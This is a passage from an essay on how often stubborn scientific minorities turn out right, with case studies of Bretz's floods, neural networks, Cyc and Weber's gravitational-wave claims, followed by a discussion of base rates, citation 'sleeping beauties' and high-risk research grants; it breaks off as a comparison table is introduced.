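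Since the nineteenth century, geologists had explained landscapes by slow processes that still operate, and a sudden catastrophe seemed to them a return to explanations based on Noah's flood. In January 1927 the Geological Society of Washington devoted a meeting to Bretz's theory. Most of the audience came from the United States Geological Survey, and several had prepared criticisms. William Alden, who had never visited the scablands, doubted that so much water had existed or that all the channels had formed at about the same time. Four great outlets from one basin have floors at nearly the same height, which suggests that water poured through all of them at once. Oscar Meinzer proposed instead that an ordinary river had cut them one after another and that later earth movements had happened to bring them level.

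James Gilluly made a better objection. He calculated that neither of the causes Bretz had suggested for the flood, a sudden warm spell or a volcanic eruption under the ice, could have melted enough ice. Bretz wrongly favoured the eruption at the time.

Joseph Pardee, a Survey geologist at the same meeting, already knew of a better source for the water. In 1910 he had described glacial Lake Missoula, which formed in western Montana when the ice sheet dammed a river. The lake held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water, enough to sustain the flow calculated by Bretz's colleague for nearly two weeks. Pardee had suggested the lake to Bretz in 1925, but Bretz thought it was too small and too young and did not accept the idea until 1928. Bretz later suspected that Pardee had considered a flood before him and that Alden, Pardee's superior, had talked him out of it. Alden warned against "premature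 publication" in a 1922 memorandum about Pardee's work in the area, but this does not prove that Bretz was right.

Finding a source for the water did not end the dispute. In 1938 Richard Foster Flint of Yale, who later wrote the field's most widely used textbooks, argued that "leisurely streams with normal discharge" had made the scablands. He cited as support similar landforms on the Snake River in Idaho, where nobody had proposed a flood. In 1968 another geologist showed that an Ice Age flood had scoured that stretch of river too.

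Opinion began to turn in June 1940, at a scientific meeting in Seattle. Pardee described coarse gravel ripples on the floor of the former lake, shaped like those on a stream bed but up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart. They implied that the lake had emptied suddenly. Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience connected it with the scablands. Flint then led a field trip there, and at every stop his colleagues offered a flood explanation that was better than his. Pardee submitted his full paper after he retired, so it did not have to go through Alden.

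Bretz had declined to attend, saying that his evidence was already in print. He had done no fieldwork in the scablands for about ten years, and he did not return until 1952, when he was nearly 70. He took a colleague whose task was to doubt every interpretation. By then, irrigation works had cut into the gravel mounds, and new maps and photographs showed giant ripples on top of one that Flint had called a river terrace. Baker thinks the 1956 report and its sequels answered all the objections. Textbooks took longer to change, and the 1971 edition of Flint's had only one sentence on the scablands. In 1979 the Geological Society of America gave Bretz its highest medal.

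Geologists took about forty years to accept Bretz's flood hypothesis, but he was never as isolated as legend has it. He had a secure post, the American Geographical Society published his work, and a few geologists, such as Aaron Waters, supported catastrophic flooding in the 1930s. Another geologist, Ira Allison, accepted that there had been a flood but attributed it to ice jams.

Geologists have since changed the details of the theory. In *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland*, Bretz (1969) reviewed the evidence that the lake had burst repeatedly, and geologists now argue about how many floods there were. They have also used the scablands to interpret giant channels on Mars and in Siberia. But they have not had to narrow Bretz's original claim that catastrophic flooding from the ice sheet's edge carved the scablands.

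### Neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The network learns by changing its weights to reduce its errors. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron. Its supporters claimed that machines could learn this way to see, and eventually to reason, without anyone writing out the rules.

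Most AI researchers preferred to write the rules. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do. The simplest example of such a limit is telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Let each input *x* be 0 or 1, and let a unit switch on when

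*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*

where *θ* is its threshold. The unit must switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *θ*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *θ* cannot be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on, which is the wrong answer.

A second layer of units removes this limit, as Minsky and Papert knew, but nobody yet had a practical way to train such a network. Although their proofs were correct, they wrongly guessed that extending the work to several layers would be "sterile". The book probably hastened a decline in neural network research that had already begun, though people often blame it for ending that research. Money and students were already moving to rule-based programs.

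Few people continued working on neural networks in the 1970s, and most of them worked outside mainstream AI. They included Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972. His supervisor had lost faith in them and kept urging him to change subject.

The field recovered in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as states of low energy and, when given a fragment, settles into the nearest one. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks of several layers. Backpropagation works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts every weight a little. Others had found the method earlier, including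 Paul Werbos in his 1974 thesis, but with little effect. In a new edition of their book in 1988, Minsky and Papert still doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones.

Neural networks were fashionable for about ten years after that. In the late 1990s, most machine learning researchers turned to other methods that worked as well on the small data sets of the time and were easier to analyse. Only a few laboratories kept working mainly on neural networks, notably those of Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. From 2004 a Canadian research institute funded a small group under Hinton that kept several of these researchers in touch.

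Early neural networks mostly lacked data and computing power. LeCun had built a network in 1989 that read handwritten digits from postcodes. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a much larger network on the same general plan.

| | LeCun's network, 1989 | The Toronto network, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Numbers describing each image | 256 | About 150,000 |
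| Adjustable weights | About 10,000 | 60 million |
| Training time | 3 days on a workstation | 5 to 6 days on two graphics processors |

The Toronto network therefore learned from roughly 100,000 times as much data. Its images came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs organised by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and it ran on processors developed for video games. Hinton has said that, besides lacking data and computing power, he and others in the 1980s chose their starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of unit.

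In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a photograph belonged to. The Toronto network failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks, including many who had spent their careers on other methods. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Today's leading AI systems are all neural networks.

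The result came 43 years after *Perceptrons*. The ImageNet winners belonged to the group that had persisted, and they used a design that the group had developed while it was out of favour. Warren and Marshall, by contrast, owed nothing to earlier defenders of the bacterial theory of ulcers, and most of the geophysicists who established continental drift were not followers of Wegener. The ImageNet winners still depended on data and chips that other people had made, and in 1975 nobody could have known when these would arrive.

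### Cyc

Minsky thought much better of Cyc, another long-running project, and often held it up as the only work in AI worth mentioning. Lenat, an American computer scientist, began it in 1984. In the 1970s he had written a program that looked for interesting mathematical ideas by following rules of thumb. It rediscovered the prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped producing new ideas. Its successor won a tournament of imaginary space battles with fleets so odd that the organisers changed the rules, but eventually it also stalled.

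Lenat concluded that such programs stall because they lack common sense. He decided that people would have to write it down by hand, as statements in a logical language, until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading.

One of Lenat's early tests was a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To understand them, a reader has to know what death is, that the two men had fought each other, and that a person can mourn an enemy. Encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader knows them, so Lenat's staff tried to supply them. The logical language allowed exceptions, so the program would conclude that a bird could fly until someone entered the fact that it was a penguin. Each statement also belonged to a context, since "Socrates is alive" was true in 450 BC and is false today. To answer a question, the program searched for a chain of statements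 that led to the answer.

In 1984 most AI researchers worked with symbols and rules, so people's doubts were more about the size of Lenat's task than about his approach. The field later turned to learning from data, and Cyc became a minority programme largely because it kept using symbols and rules.

The doubts about size were reasonable. Early on, Lenat's staff needed about 80 minutes to write and check one rule. In 2001 he estimated that a typical person knows about 100 million things of this kind. At 80 minutes each and 2,000 working hours a year, writing and checking them all would take about 67,000 person-years. The project therefore depended on the program soon taking over the work, and Lenat kept postponing the date when it would.

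| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The pump will be primed by 1995 |
| 1995 | Cyc will start learning by itself within about ten years |
| 2001 | Cyc will hold 100 million statements by 2007, and know all that humanity knows by about 2011 |

In 2016 Douglas Lenat said that Cyc was essentially done and that what remained was mostly specialist knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a new company formed to sell Cyc's abilities. Lucid was helping doctors at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies; the doctors could type their questions in ordinary English.

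Liu's *Cyc*, a history published online in 2025, gives a total of 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. That is about 7 dollars and eight minutes of work per statement, so the later ones went in much faster than the first. At that rate, 100 million statements would still have taken more than 6,000 person-years. The change of task may also have sped up the work, because writing down a client's business rules is easier than working out what everybody knows.

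A research consortium of American technology companies paid for the project's first ten years. In the mid-1990s Lenat moved it into his own company, Cycorp, which for many years probably earned about half its money from military and intelligence agencies. He led the work until he died in August 2023.

No experiment ever settled whether Lenat was right. Cycorp did not enter Cyc in public tests of AI, and outside researchers found the system hard to use. Lenat's main argument had been that a program could not learn much by reading until people had given it hand-written common sense. The strongest evidence against the programme came from a rival approach, neural networks. Networks trained on very large amounts of text learned to answer everyday questions like the one about Wellington without being given any hand-written common sense first.

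Near the end of his life Lenat argued for adding an engine like Cyc to a language model, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for such combinations, and his *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* honours Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. A combination may yet prove useful, but it would be a much smaller achievement than the self-teaching machine Lenat had promised. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world, but regards Cyc as a magnificent experiment which showed that logic alone is not enough.

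People disagree about Cyc's legacy. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years and later became a senior engineer at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Liu finds little in Cyc's known commercial uses that established software companies do not also offer. Guha knows the early work better, but he is judging a project he helped build.

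Cyc's 30 million checked statements might have been valuable to other researchers even though its core claim was false. Cycorp released part of the collection in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017, and a larger version for researchers ended about two years later. It is therefore fair to call the attempt to reach general intelligence this way "wasted", and the company's secrecy made the waste greater than necessary.

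### Weber and gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Einstein predicted them in 1916. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, began trying to detect them in the late 1950s, when hardly anyone thought it possible.

Weber's detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, hung in a vacuum. He expected a passing wave to squeeze and stretch a cylinder slightly and leave it vibrating. The National Academies compare this to sound making a tuning fork vibrate. Crystals attached to the cylinder turned its vibrations, at about 1,660 a second, into electrical signals, and could register a change in length of around 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

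Heat, passing lorries and other disturbances also make a cylinder vibrate, so Weber used two detectors about 1,000 kilometres apart, one in Maryland and one near Chicago, and looked for pulses that appeared in both at once. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. If each detector produces 100 random pulses a day, and two pulses count as simultaneous when they fall within half a second of each other, chance alone gives 100 × 100 ÷ 86,400, or about 0.12 coincidences a day, which is one every nine days. Weber measured the chance rate in his own data by comparing one record with a delayed copy of the other. Real waves could not produce matching pulses in records that were out of step, so any excess without the delay had to have a common cause.

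In 1969 he announced 17 coincidences, according to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016). By 1973 he was claiming about seven more a day than chance would produce, mostly when the detectors faced the centre of the galaxy.

### Why physicists rejected the signals

Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* reports that Weber's rate was about 1,000 times higher than calculations from Einstein's theory allowed. Waves that strong carry away a lot of energy, and therefore mass. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* explains that even one such event a day at the galactic centre would have removed so much mass from the galaxy that its outermost stars should have visibly shifted as gravity weakened.

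Physicists still took Weber seriously enough to build their own detectors, but six other experiments found nothing. Richard Garwin of IBM recorded one pulse in six months, which was most likely noise, according to *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017). The critics exchanged data and computer programs to check one another, and tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data. When they fed artificial pulses of known energy into their detectors, they could detect the pulses, but Weber's method missed them.

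Weber admitted that an error in one of his programs had created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's, but the two sets of data had been taken four hours apart, so no wave could have caused them.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists during the dispute, beginning with a 5,000-mile drive across North America in 1972. Collins (2011), in *Gravity's Ghost*, recalls that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber any longer, and that Weber never changed his mind.

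Collins used the case to describe what he called the experimenters' regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains it, scientists judge a result to be correct if a good detector produced it, and they judge a detector to be good if it gives correct results. Nobody had ever detected a gravitational wave, so detectors could not be tested on a real one. Artificial pulses do not fully solve the problem, because real waves might have a different shape. Collins concluded that physicists ended the dispute by negotiation, in which careers and interests mattered as well as evidence. He also denied that the six negative experiments were true replications.

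The regress is a difficulty for anyone searching for something new, but it is not a good defence of Weber. The four-hour mistake showed that his procedure could find coincidences where there were none, and we can see that without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like. The objection about replication is also weak, since one German group made its experiment as similar to Weber's as possible and still found nothing. Collins has a stronger case about how the dispute ended. In 1976 Weber published new data in which his signal did not depend on where he set the threshold for a pulse. This answered one of the main accusations against him, but nobody replied.

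### Thirty years of defence

Weber kept working until he died in 2000 and continued to receive some funding. In 1982 he and a group in Rome reported a coincident signal, but it was significant in only one of three periods of data, and they found effects of similar size when they compared records offset in time. In 1984 he claimed that a small sapphire crystal could scatter neutrinos, particles that normally pass through the whole Earth, more than 10²⁰ times as strongly as accepted theory allowed. Other physicists showed that his calculation was wrong. Two groups tested the claim anyway in the 1990s and found no such effect. The second group's measurements limited any force from the Sun's neutrinos to at most 1/530 of the force he had reported. He and others also claimed that their detectors had picked up gravitational waves from a supernova in 1987, but the most prestigious journals refused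 to publish these claims, according to Cardiff University's *Gravity's Shadow*, a summary of Collins's longer history.

Gravitational waves do exist. In September 2015 the two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), in Louisiana and Washington State, recorded waves from the merger of two black holes. Each detector uses a laser to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms. The wave changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹, whereas Weber's cylinders could sense changes no smaller than about one part in 10¹⁶. The energy of a wave at a given frequency grows with the square of its strength, so a wave just strong enough for Weber to detect would have carried about ten billion times as much energy past the Earth. Physicists have now detected several hundred gravitational waves, according to Big Think.

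### What to call Weber's programme

The successful search for gravitational waves owed a great deal to Weber. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) lists twelve groups that built detectors because of his work. Two physicists who rejected his results wrote in 1978 that none of the research in the field would be happening without him. His former student Robert Forward built an early laser detector. Ronald Drever, who had tested Weber's claims experimentally, co-founded LIGO. Like Weber, LIGO's physicists look for the same signal in widely separated detectors. The American Astronomical Society named an award for instruments after Weber.

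"Vindicated" still does not fit. During the dispute, Weber claimed that his cylinders had recorded gravitational waves, and no former opponent has come to accept that claim. Einstein had predicted the waves, and most of Weber's critics also believed they existed. "Wasted" does not fit either, because a wasted programme leaves little else of use, and Weber's left a new branch of astronomy.

Dividing Weber's career at about 1975 eases the difficulty. Before then, he was pursuing the idea that a laboratory instrument could detect gravitational waves, which few others thought worth trying. He was right, although his own instruments were far too crude. Even his mistaken announcement helped, because it gave other physicists a reason to build detectors, and then to build better ones when they failed to confirm it. After 1975 he was defending signals that other physicists had examined and rejected.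 This was persistence in the strict sense, and in 25 years it produced nothing that later physicists used.

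## How often stubborn minorities turn out right

Wegener, Bretz, Warren and Marshall, and the researchers who stayed with neural networks all turned out to be right. Fleischmann, Pons and Lenat did not, and Weber's record is mixed. People retell these stories because they are dramatic, so the high proportion of winners among them is very weak evidence that stubborn minorities are usually right.

To find a base rate, someone would have to define a group of minority programmes without looking at how they ended, find all its members, wait until most had ended, and count the vindicated ones. Nobody seems to have done this. According to *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012), scholars had until then studied scientific controversies only through popular examples, not quantitatively. The paper compares articles that drew a published criticism with articles that did not, and finds that criticism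 is an early sign of many later citations. Citations measure how much attention a disputed article gets, not whether it was right.

### Lists of wronged geniuses

William Beaty, an American engineer, keeps an online list called "Ridiculed Discoverers, Vindicated Mavericks". In 2017 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes essays about science, checked whether other scientists had really scorned the first ten people on it. The list is alphabetical, so he did not choose the names.

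| Entry | What Alexander found | Fits the story? |
|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius, chemist | His examiners doubted his thesis, but leading chemists competed to work with him | No |
| Hannes Alfvén, physicist | Colleagues ignored his ideas for about thirty years | Yes |
| John Baird, television pioneer | Witnesses at his demonstration were amazed | No |
| Robert Bakker, palaeontologist | He learned from his own professor that dinosaurs were warm-blooded | No |
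| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, physicists | Beaty admits that this entry was a mistake | No |
| J Harlen Bretz, geologist | The story is basically right | Yes |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, astrophysicist | Arthur Eddington attacked his theory, but other physicists quietly supported him | Half |
| Ernst Chladni, who studied meteorites | Scorn for his work lasted only a few years | Half |
| Francis Crick and James Watson, biologists | Beaty concedes that nobody ridiculed them | No |
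| Christian Doppler, physicist | No trace of ridicule | No |

That comes to three out of ten. Most of the others met only brief doubt, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a fairly large movement. Alexander guesses that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. Even Bretz, whom he counts as a full example, had a secure job and a few allies.

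Beaty replied to the essay, and Alexander answered him. Beaty claims less for mavericks than his list suggests, since he concedes that at least 99 per cent of fringe announcements are bogus. In a guest editorial for the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, Beaty (2024) contrasts a minority of legitimate frontier researchers with a large population of "True Believers" and writes that "no method exists" to separate them. He adds that he was a crackpot himself in his early decades.

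The figure of 99 per cent is a guess, and other people have made different ones. In *They laughed at Galileo*, the physicist Ted Bunn writes only that very few crazy ideas have turned out to be right compared with the number that turned out to be crazy. Dahlgren, in *The mad scientist is probably mad*, supposes that one in 1,000 crazy-seeming scientists was a genius in the twentieth century and that today it might be one in a million. Beaty's upper limit is 10,000 times higher than Dahlgren's figure for today, and neither figure is based on a count.

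Alexander's check doesn't give a rate either. Everyone on Beaty's list was supposed to be right, so the check shows only how many of them really had to hold out against a hostile field. In *Fringe Theories*, Gradowski (2024) argues that scientists should tolerate fringe theories, because they ridiculed many theories that are now mainstream and so delayed important research. She may be right about the delays, but these theories all succeeded, so they don't show how often fringe theories succeed. If a field has 40 accepted theories, and 20 of them began among 1,000 fringe ideas, then half of the accepted theories started on the fringe, but only 2 per cent of the fringe ideas succeeded.

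A few collections include people who were wrong. The editors of the book *Rebels, Mavericks, and Heretics in Biology* seem to regard four of their scientists as unsuccessful, according to a review on the site Was Darwin Wrong? The reviewer also counts eleven who neither won a Nobel Prize nor faced ridicule, which makes it unclear what qualified them as rebels. In contrast to Beaty's list, the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* collects beliefs that most contemporaries thought misguided and that never caught on. It is a useful corrective, but people remember these beliefs only because the scientists who held them were famous for something else.

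### The failures nobody writes about

A researcher whose idea fails usually moves on to something else, and few publishers want a book about the failure. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) makes the same point about papers, noting that no known study checks whether the many ignored publications of earlier periods were valid.

Let *V* be the number of vindicated programmes in a group and *W* the number of wasted ones. Let *r* be the recording rate of the vindicated programmes, which is the chance that people remember one and write about it, and let *s* be the recording rate of the wasted ones. The share of vindicated programmes in the written record is then

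observed share = *V*·*r* / (*V*·*r* + *W*·*s*)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 programmes are right, and that historians cover 90 per cent of the right ones but only 2 per cent of the wrong ones. The record will contain 18 right programmes and about 20 wrong ones (980 × 0.02 = 19.6). Someone who reads the whole record will see a success rate of about 48 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of right programmes divided by the number of wrong ones:

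observed odds = true odds × *r*/*s*

A reader who knew the ratio *r*/*s* could use the share of programmes in the books that were right to calculate the true share. If half of the programmes in the books were right, the true share would be 17 per cent for a ratio of 5, about 2 per cent for 45, and 0.2 per cent for 500. Nobody knows the ratio, because calculating *s* requires a list of the failures that nobody wrote about.

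The failures that people write about are also unusual. People wrote books about cold fusion because it began with a press conference and a promise of almost unlimited energy, whereas a quiet failure in soil chemistry leaves only a few little-read papers. Recorded failures are therefore probably more dramatic than typical ones, which can make wrong programmes seem easier to recognise than they are.

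*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models a similar imbalance among single experiments. If journals publish few negative results, scientists may come to accept false claims as facts. Accuracy improves greatly if journals publish more negative results about claims that are close to general acceptance, and editors may well do this, since a negative result is surprising by then. Historians probably follow the same pattern and are more likely to write a book about a failure if many people once believed in it.

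### Unfinished cases and brief doubts

The formula leaves out unresolved programmes. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 programmes are vindicated, 780 are wasted and 200 are still open. The final share vindicated could be anything from 2 per cent, if all the open ones fail, to 22 per cent, if they all succeed. The date of the count matters too. Someone counting carefully in 1950, 38 years after Wegener's lecture, would have put continental drift among the failures or the open cases, and someone counting in 1975 would have done the same with neural networks.

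Beaty also counted brief doubt as persecution. If Alexander's three in ten held generally, only 6 of the 20 right programmes would have survived a long rejection, and the share of right programmes would fall to about 0.6 per cent. But a fair count would also exclude the wrong programmes whose supporters gave up within a few years. If only 100 of the 980 wrong programmes lasted longer than that, the share would be 6 out of 106, or nearly 6 per cent. Stricter counting could therefore raise or lower the rate.

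### How wide to draw the group

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 programmes belong to people with no training in the field, and that one of these programmes is right. The other 100 belong to qualified specialists with published data, and 19 of these are right. The success rate is then 2 per cent overall, 19 per cent for the specialists and about 0.1 per cent for the rest.

The difference can affect what a person should do. For the invented researcher in the first section, a year on the rejected theory is worth 60*p* − 3 units at a credence of *p*, and a year on the majority's theory is worth 1. The rejected theory is the better choice only if *p* is above about 6.7 per cent, so she should work on it if she takes the specialists' 19 per cent as her credence, but not if she starts from the 2 per cent for everybody.

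A scientist who estimates her chances of being right from the record of past dissenters has to choose her comparison group using facts that people could check at the time. If she compares herself only with specialists whose data later held up, the share who turned out right will be close to 100 per cent, but she cannot know whether she belongs in that group.

Campanario and Martin (2004), in *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, describe a group of this narrow kind. They contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who reject established theories in physics and asked how they got funding, published their work and dealt with attacks. Their six examples include Halton Arp, an astronomer at the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories who disputed the Big Bang, and Robert Jahn, a Princeton engineering professor who studied whether minds can affect matter.

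Twenty-two years later, physicists still accept the theories that the six challenged, so none of them has been vindicated. Six people are too few to give a rate. Even if 39 per cent of such dissidents were right, about one group of six in twenty would contain nobody who was right. The sample also leaves out any dissident who had already won by 2004. But Campanario and Martin chose their names while the dissidents were still arguing their cases, whereas a list of vindicated geniuses is made after the outcome is known. Although they think physics should be more open to dissent, they too say that most challenges to orthodoxy are judged wrong.

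### Papers that people recognised late

Citation databases come closer to a complete count, because they list every paper in the journals they cover, including the failures. Researchers can also use them to find papers that hardly anyone cited for years before they became popular. Anthony van Raan, who studies citations, named these papers "sleeping beauties" in 2004.

Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better late than never?*, took almost 450,000 papers published in 1980 and tracked their citations until 2000. Sixty papers had at most one citation in their first three years but later collected at least 50, and at least ten times the average for their journal. Sixteen had at most two citations in their first five years and then met the same standard. When the standard was instead 100 later citations, whatever the journal, the counts were 77 and 29.

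One of the 60 is a Japanese paper on why gallium nitride glows yellow. Other scientists had cited it only twice by 1992, when the subject was beginning to attract wide interest, but by 2004 it had 261 citations.

In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) use data from the citation index that Eugene Garfield founded. They report that the 60 late successes were 1.3 in every 10,000 papers, and conclude that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. That rate is a share of all papers, most of which were not ignored. A researcher whose work goes unnoticed needs the rate among ignored papers. About 40 per cent of the papers, or 180,000, had no citations in their first three years, so fewer than one in 3,000 of these became a late success. Of the papers still uncited after five years, 0.3 per cent went on to collect more than 15 citations,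 compared with 25 per cent of all papers.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". They studied 22 million papers from all fields over more than a century, and gave each a "beauty coefficient" instead of setting a threshold. To calculate it, they draw a straight line on a graph from the paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. If *c* is the number of citations in a given year and *ℓ* is the height of the line in that year, the coefficient is

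*B* = sum of (*ℓ* − *c*) / max(1, *c*)

over all years up to the peak. Suppose a paper has no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next year, its best. The line rises by 2 a year, and the gaps of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 add up to 90. If the same burst came after twenty years, the coefficient would be 190. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0.

The paper with the highest coefficient is the chemist Herbert Freundlich's 1906 study of how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, whose citations took off in 2002. The coefficients form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. This is what Ke and colleagues mean by "not exceptional", and extreme cases can still be rare. A coefficient of about 33 is enough to put a paper in the top 1 per cent.

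Estimating how often stubborn minorities turn out right requires a count of all the rejected ideas they defended, which these studies don't provide. Ke and colleagues included only papers with at least one citation, which left out about 13 million of the 35 million in their database. A paper can also be little cited without having been rejected. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. This suggests that many of these papers went unnoticed until people in other fields could use them, rather than being rejected by specialists who later changed their minds.

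Being cited often does not show that a paper was right, either. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and their paper ranks 14th among the sleeping beauties. Physicists now cite it mostly for the connection it describes between distant particles, and most reject its conclusion. Some late bursts of citations may not reflect a paper's merits. The simulation in *A mathematical theory of citing*, in which scientists choose their references largely at random, also produces sleeping beauties.

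The definition also matters, as does the choice of group. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, examined the 1980 paper in which Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition". Other people had cited it only ten times by 2004, and it began to attract more attention in 2007. It is a sleeping beauty by van Raan's rules but not by Garfield's own, which allowed at most ten citations in the first ten years and counted self-citations. Garfield had cited the paper so often that it had 21 citations by 1990.

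Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that the chance of a rarely cited paper becoming widely cited falls steeply the longer it has been neglected, which bears on how long to persist.

### Grants for risky projects

Funding agencies know about every project they have paid for, including those that failed. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in the European Union, describes its projects as high-risk and high-gain. Since 2015 it has had panels of scientists grade samples of finished projects. The scale in the ERC's *2019 qualitative evaluation projects* runs from "scientific breakthrough" to "no appreciable scientific contribution".

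| Year of review | Projects | Breakthrough | Major advance | Incremental | Nothing appreciable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 199 | 22% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 2016 | 155 | 25% | 48% | 26% | 1% |
| 2020 | 225 | 18% | 64% | 18% | 1% |

The first row is based on the counts in Science|Business' *European Research Council analysis finds grants leading to breakthroughs and advances*. The figures for 2016 come from Research Professional News' *ERC hails project 'breakthroughs'* (2017), and those for 2020 from Science|Business' *ERC claims projects it funds consistently lead to scientific advances and breakthroughs* (2021). The ERC drew the projects at random in 2016 and 2020, so these reviews are much better evidence than any list of anecdotes.

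Yet hardly any of these projects can have been minority programmes. The ERC had received more than 60,000 proposals since 2007 and funded about 6,000 of them, so specialists had already chosen each project over about nine others. Many of the judges who graded the projects had also served on ERC panels, according to Research Professional News' *Review commissioned by flagship funder finds four-fifths of projects achieved breakthroughs*. The grade also measures how much a project contributed, not whether its core claim was true.

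A failure rate of 1 per cent seems too low for high-risk research. Perhaps the projects were fairly safe, or the judges were generous, or a competent team nearly always produces something of value. Times Higher Education's *Fifth of European Research Council grants lead to 'breakthrough'* reports that the 2017 review found riskier projects significantly more likely to lead to breakthroughs. But if the same panels rated both risk and success, they may have remembered a project as risky because it succeeded. The ERC also graded the 2020 sample only two or three years after the projects ended. A review of projects funded between 2007 and 2013, described in ERC (2024), allowed more time for results to mature.

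A programme at the US National Science Foundation came closer to funding scientists with minority views. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let the foundation's staff support risky ideas that might not have passed ordinary peer review. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes an evaluation of the programme that the research institute SRI International carried out for the foundation. The Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation, considers the evaluation's results very favourable and uses them to argue for more small, fast grants. The results may well support that case, since a few large successes can make up for many small failures. But an idea can be too new or too odd for peer review without specialists having rejected it, so the scientists this programme funded are also a wider group than stubborn minorities.

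The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2021) went further, using citations and surveys to compare winners of its award for "transformative" research with winners of another high-risk award and with holders of its standard grants. The surveys found no significant difference in transformative potential between the two high-risk awards, but the samples were so small that the evaluators warned against drawing firm conclusions from the survey results.

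### Good theories that a field wrongly dropped

In their study of ulcer research, Radomski and colleagues write that cases of scientists prematurely abandoning or ignoring a good theory are "already quite rare". Their most prominent examples are Gregor Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. They explain that a field seldom unites against a theory that is better than its rivals, and that it usually splits into open controversy instead.

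Even this short list may be too long. According to Mir and Ausloos, Garfield argued in 1970 that scientists had not overlooked the importance of Mendel's work as completely as people thought.

If scientists rarely abandon good theories, the number of vindicated programmes, *V*, must be small, and so the base rate is probably low too. But the recording problem also affects this evidence, since a good theory that nobody revives never joins the list. The list could be short because scientists seldom abandon good theories, or because they often do and seldom find out.

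Radomski and colleagues suggest searching the archives for grant applications that proposed to study the bacterial theory. Old applications, including rejected ones, would make a good basis for a general count because applicants had to state their core claims before anyone knew the outcome, and the funder kept applications for hopeless ideas as well as brilliant ones.

Such a count would have to cover many programmes. If 2 per cent of rejected programmes were right, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that a set of 100 included none of them. A set of 1,000 would usually include between 11 and 29. The applications would also have to be old. Continental drift took 54 years to win acceptance, so a similar programme that began after about 1972 might still look like a failure today.

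## Which signs told the cases apart before the outcome was known

A researcher deciding whether to continue needs signs she can check while the dispute is still open. The table tests nine candidate signs on the seven programmes. For each programme, the entries count only what people knew by a date when most specialists still rejected or doubted it. The programmes in the first four columns turned out right.

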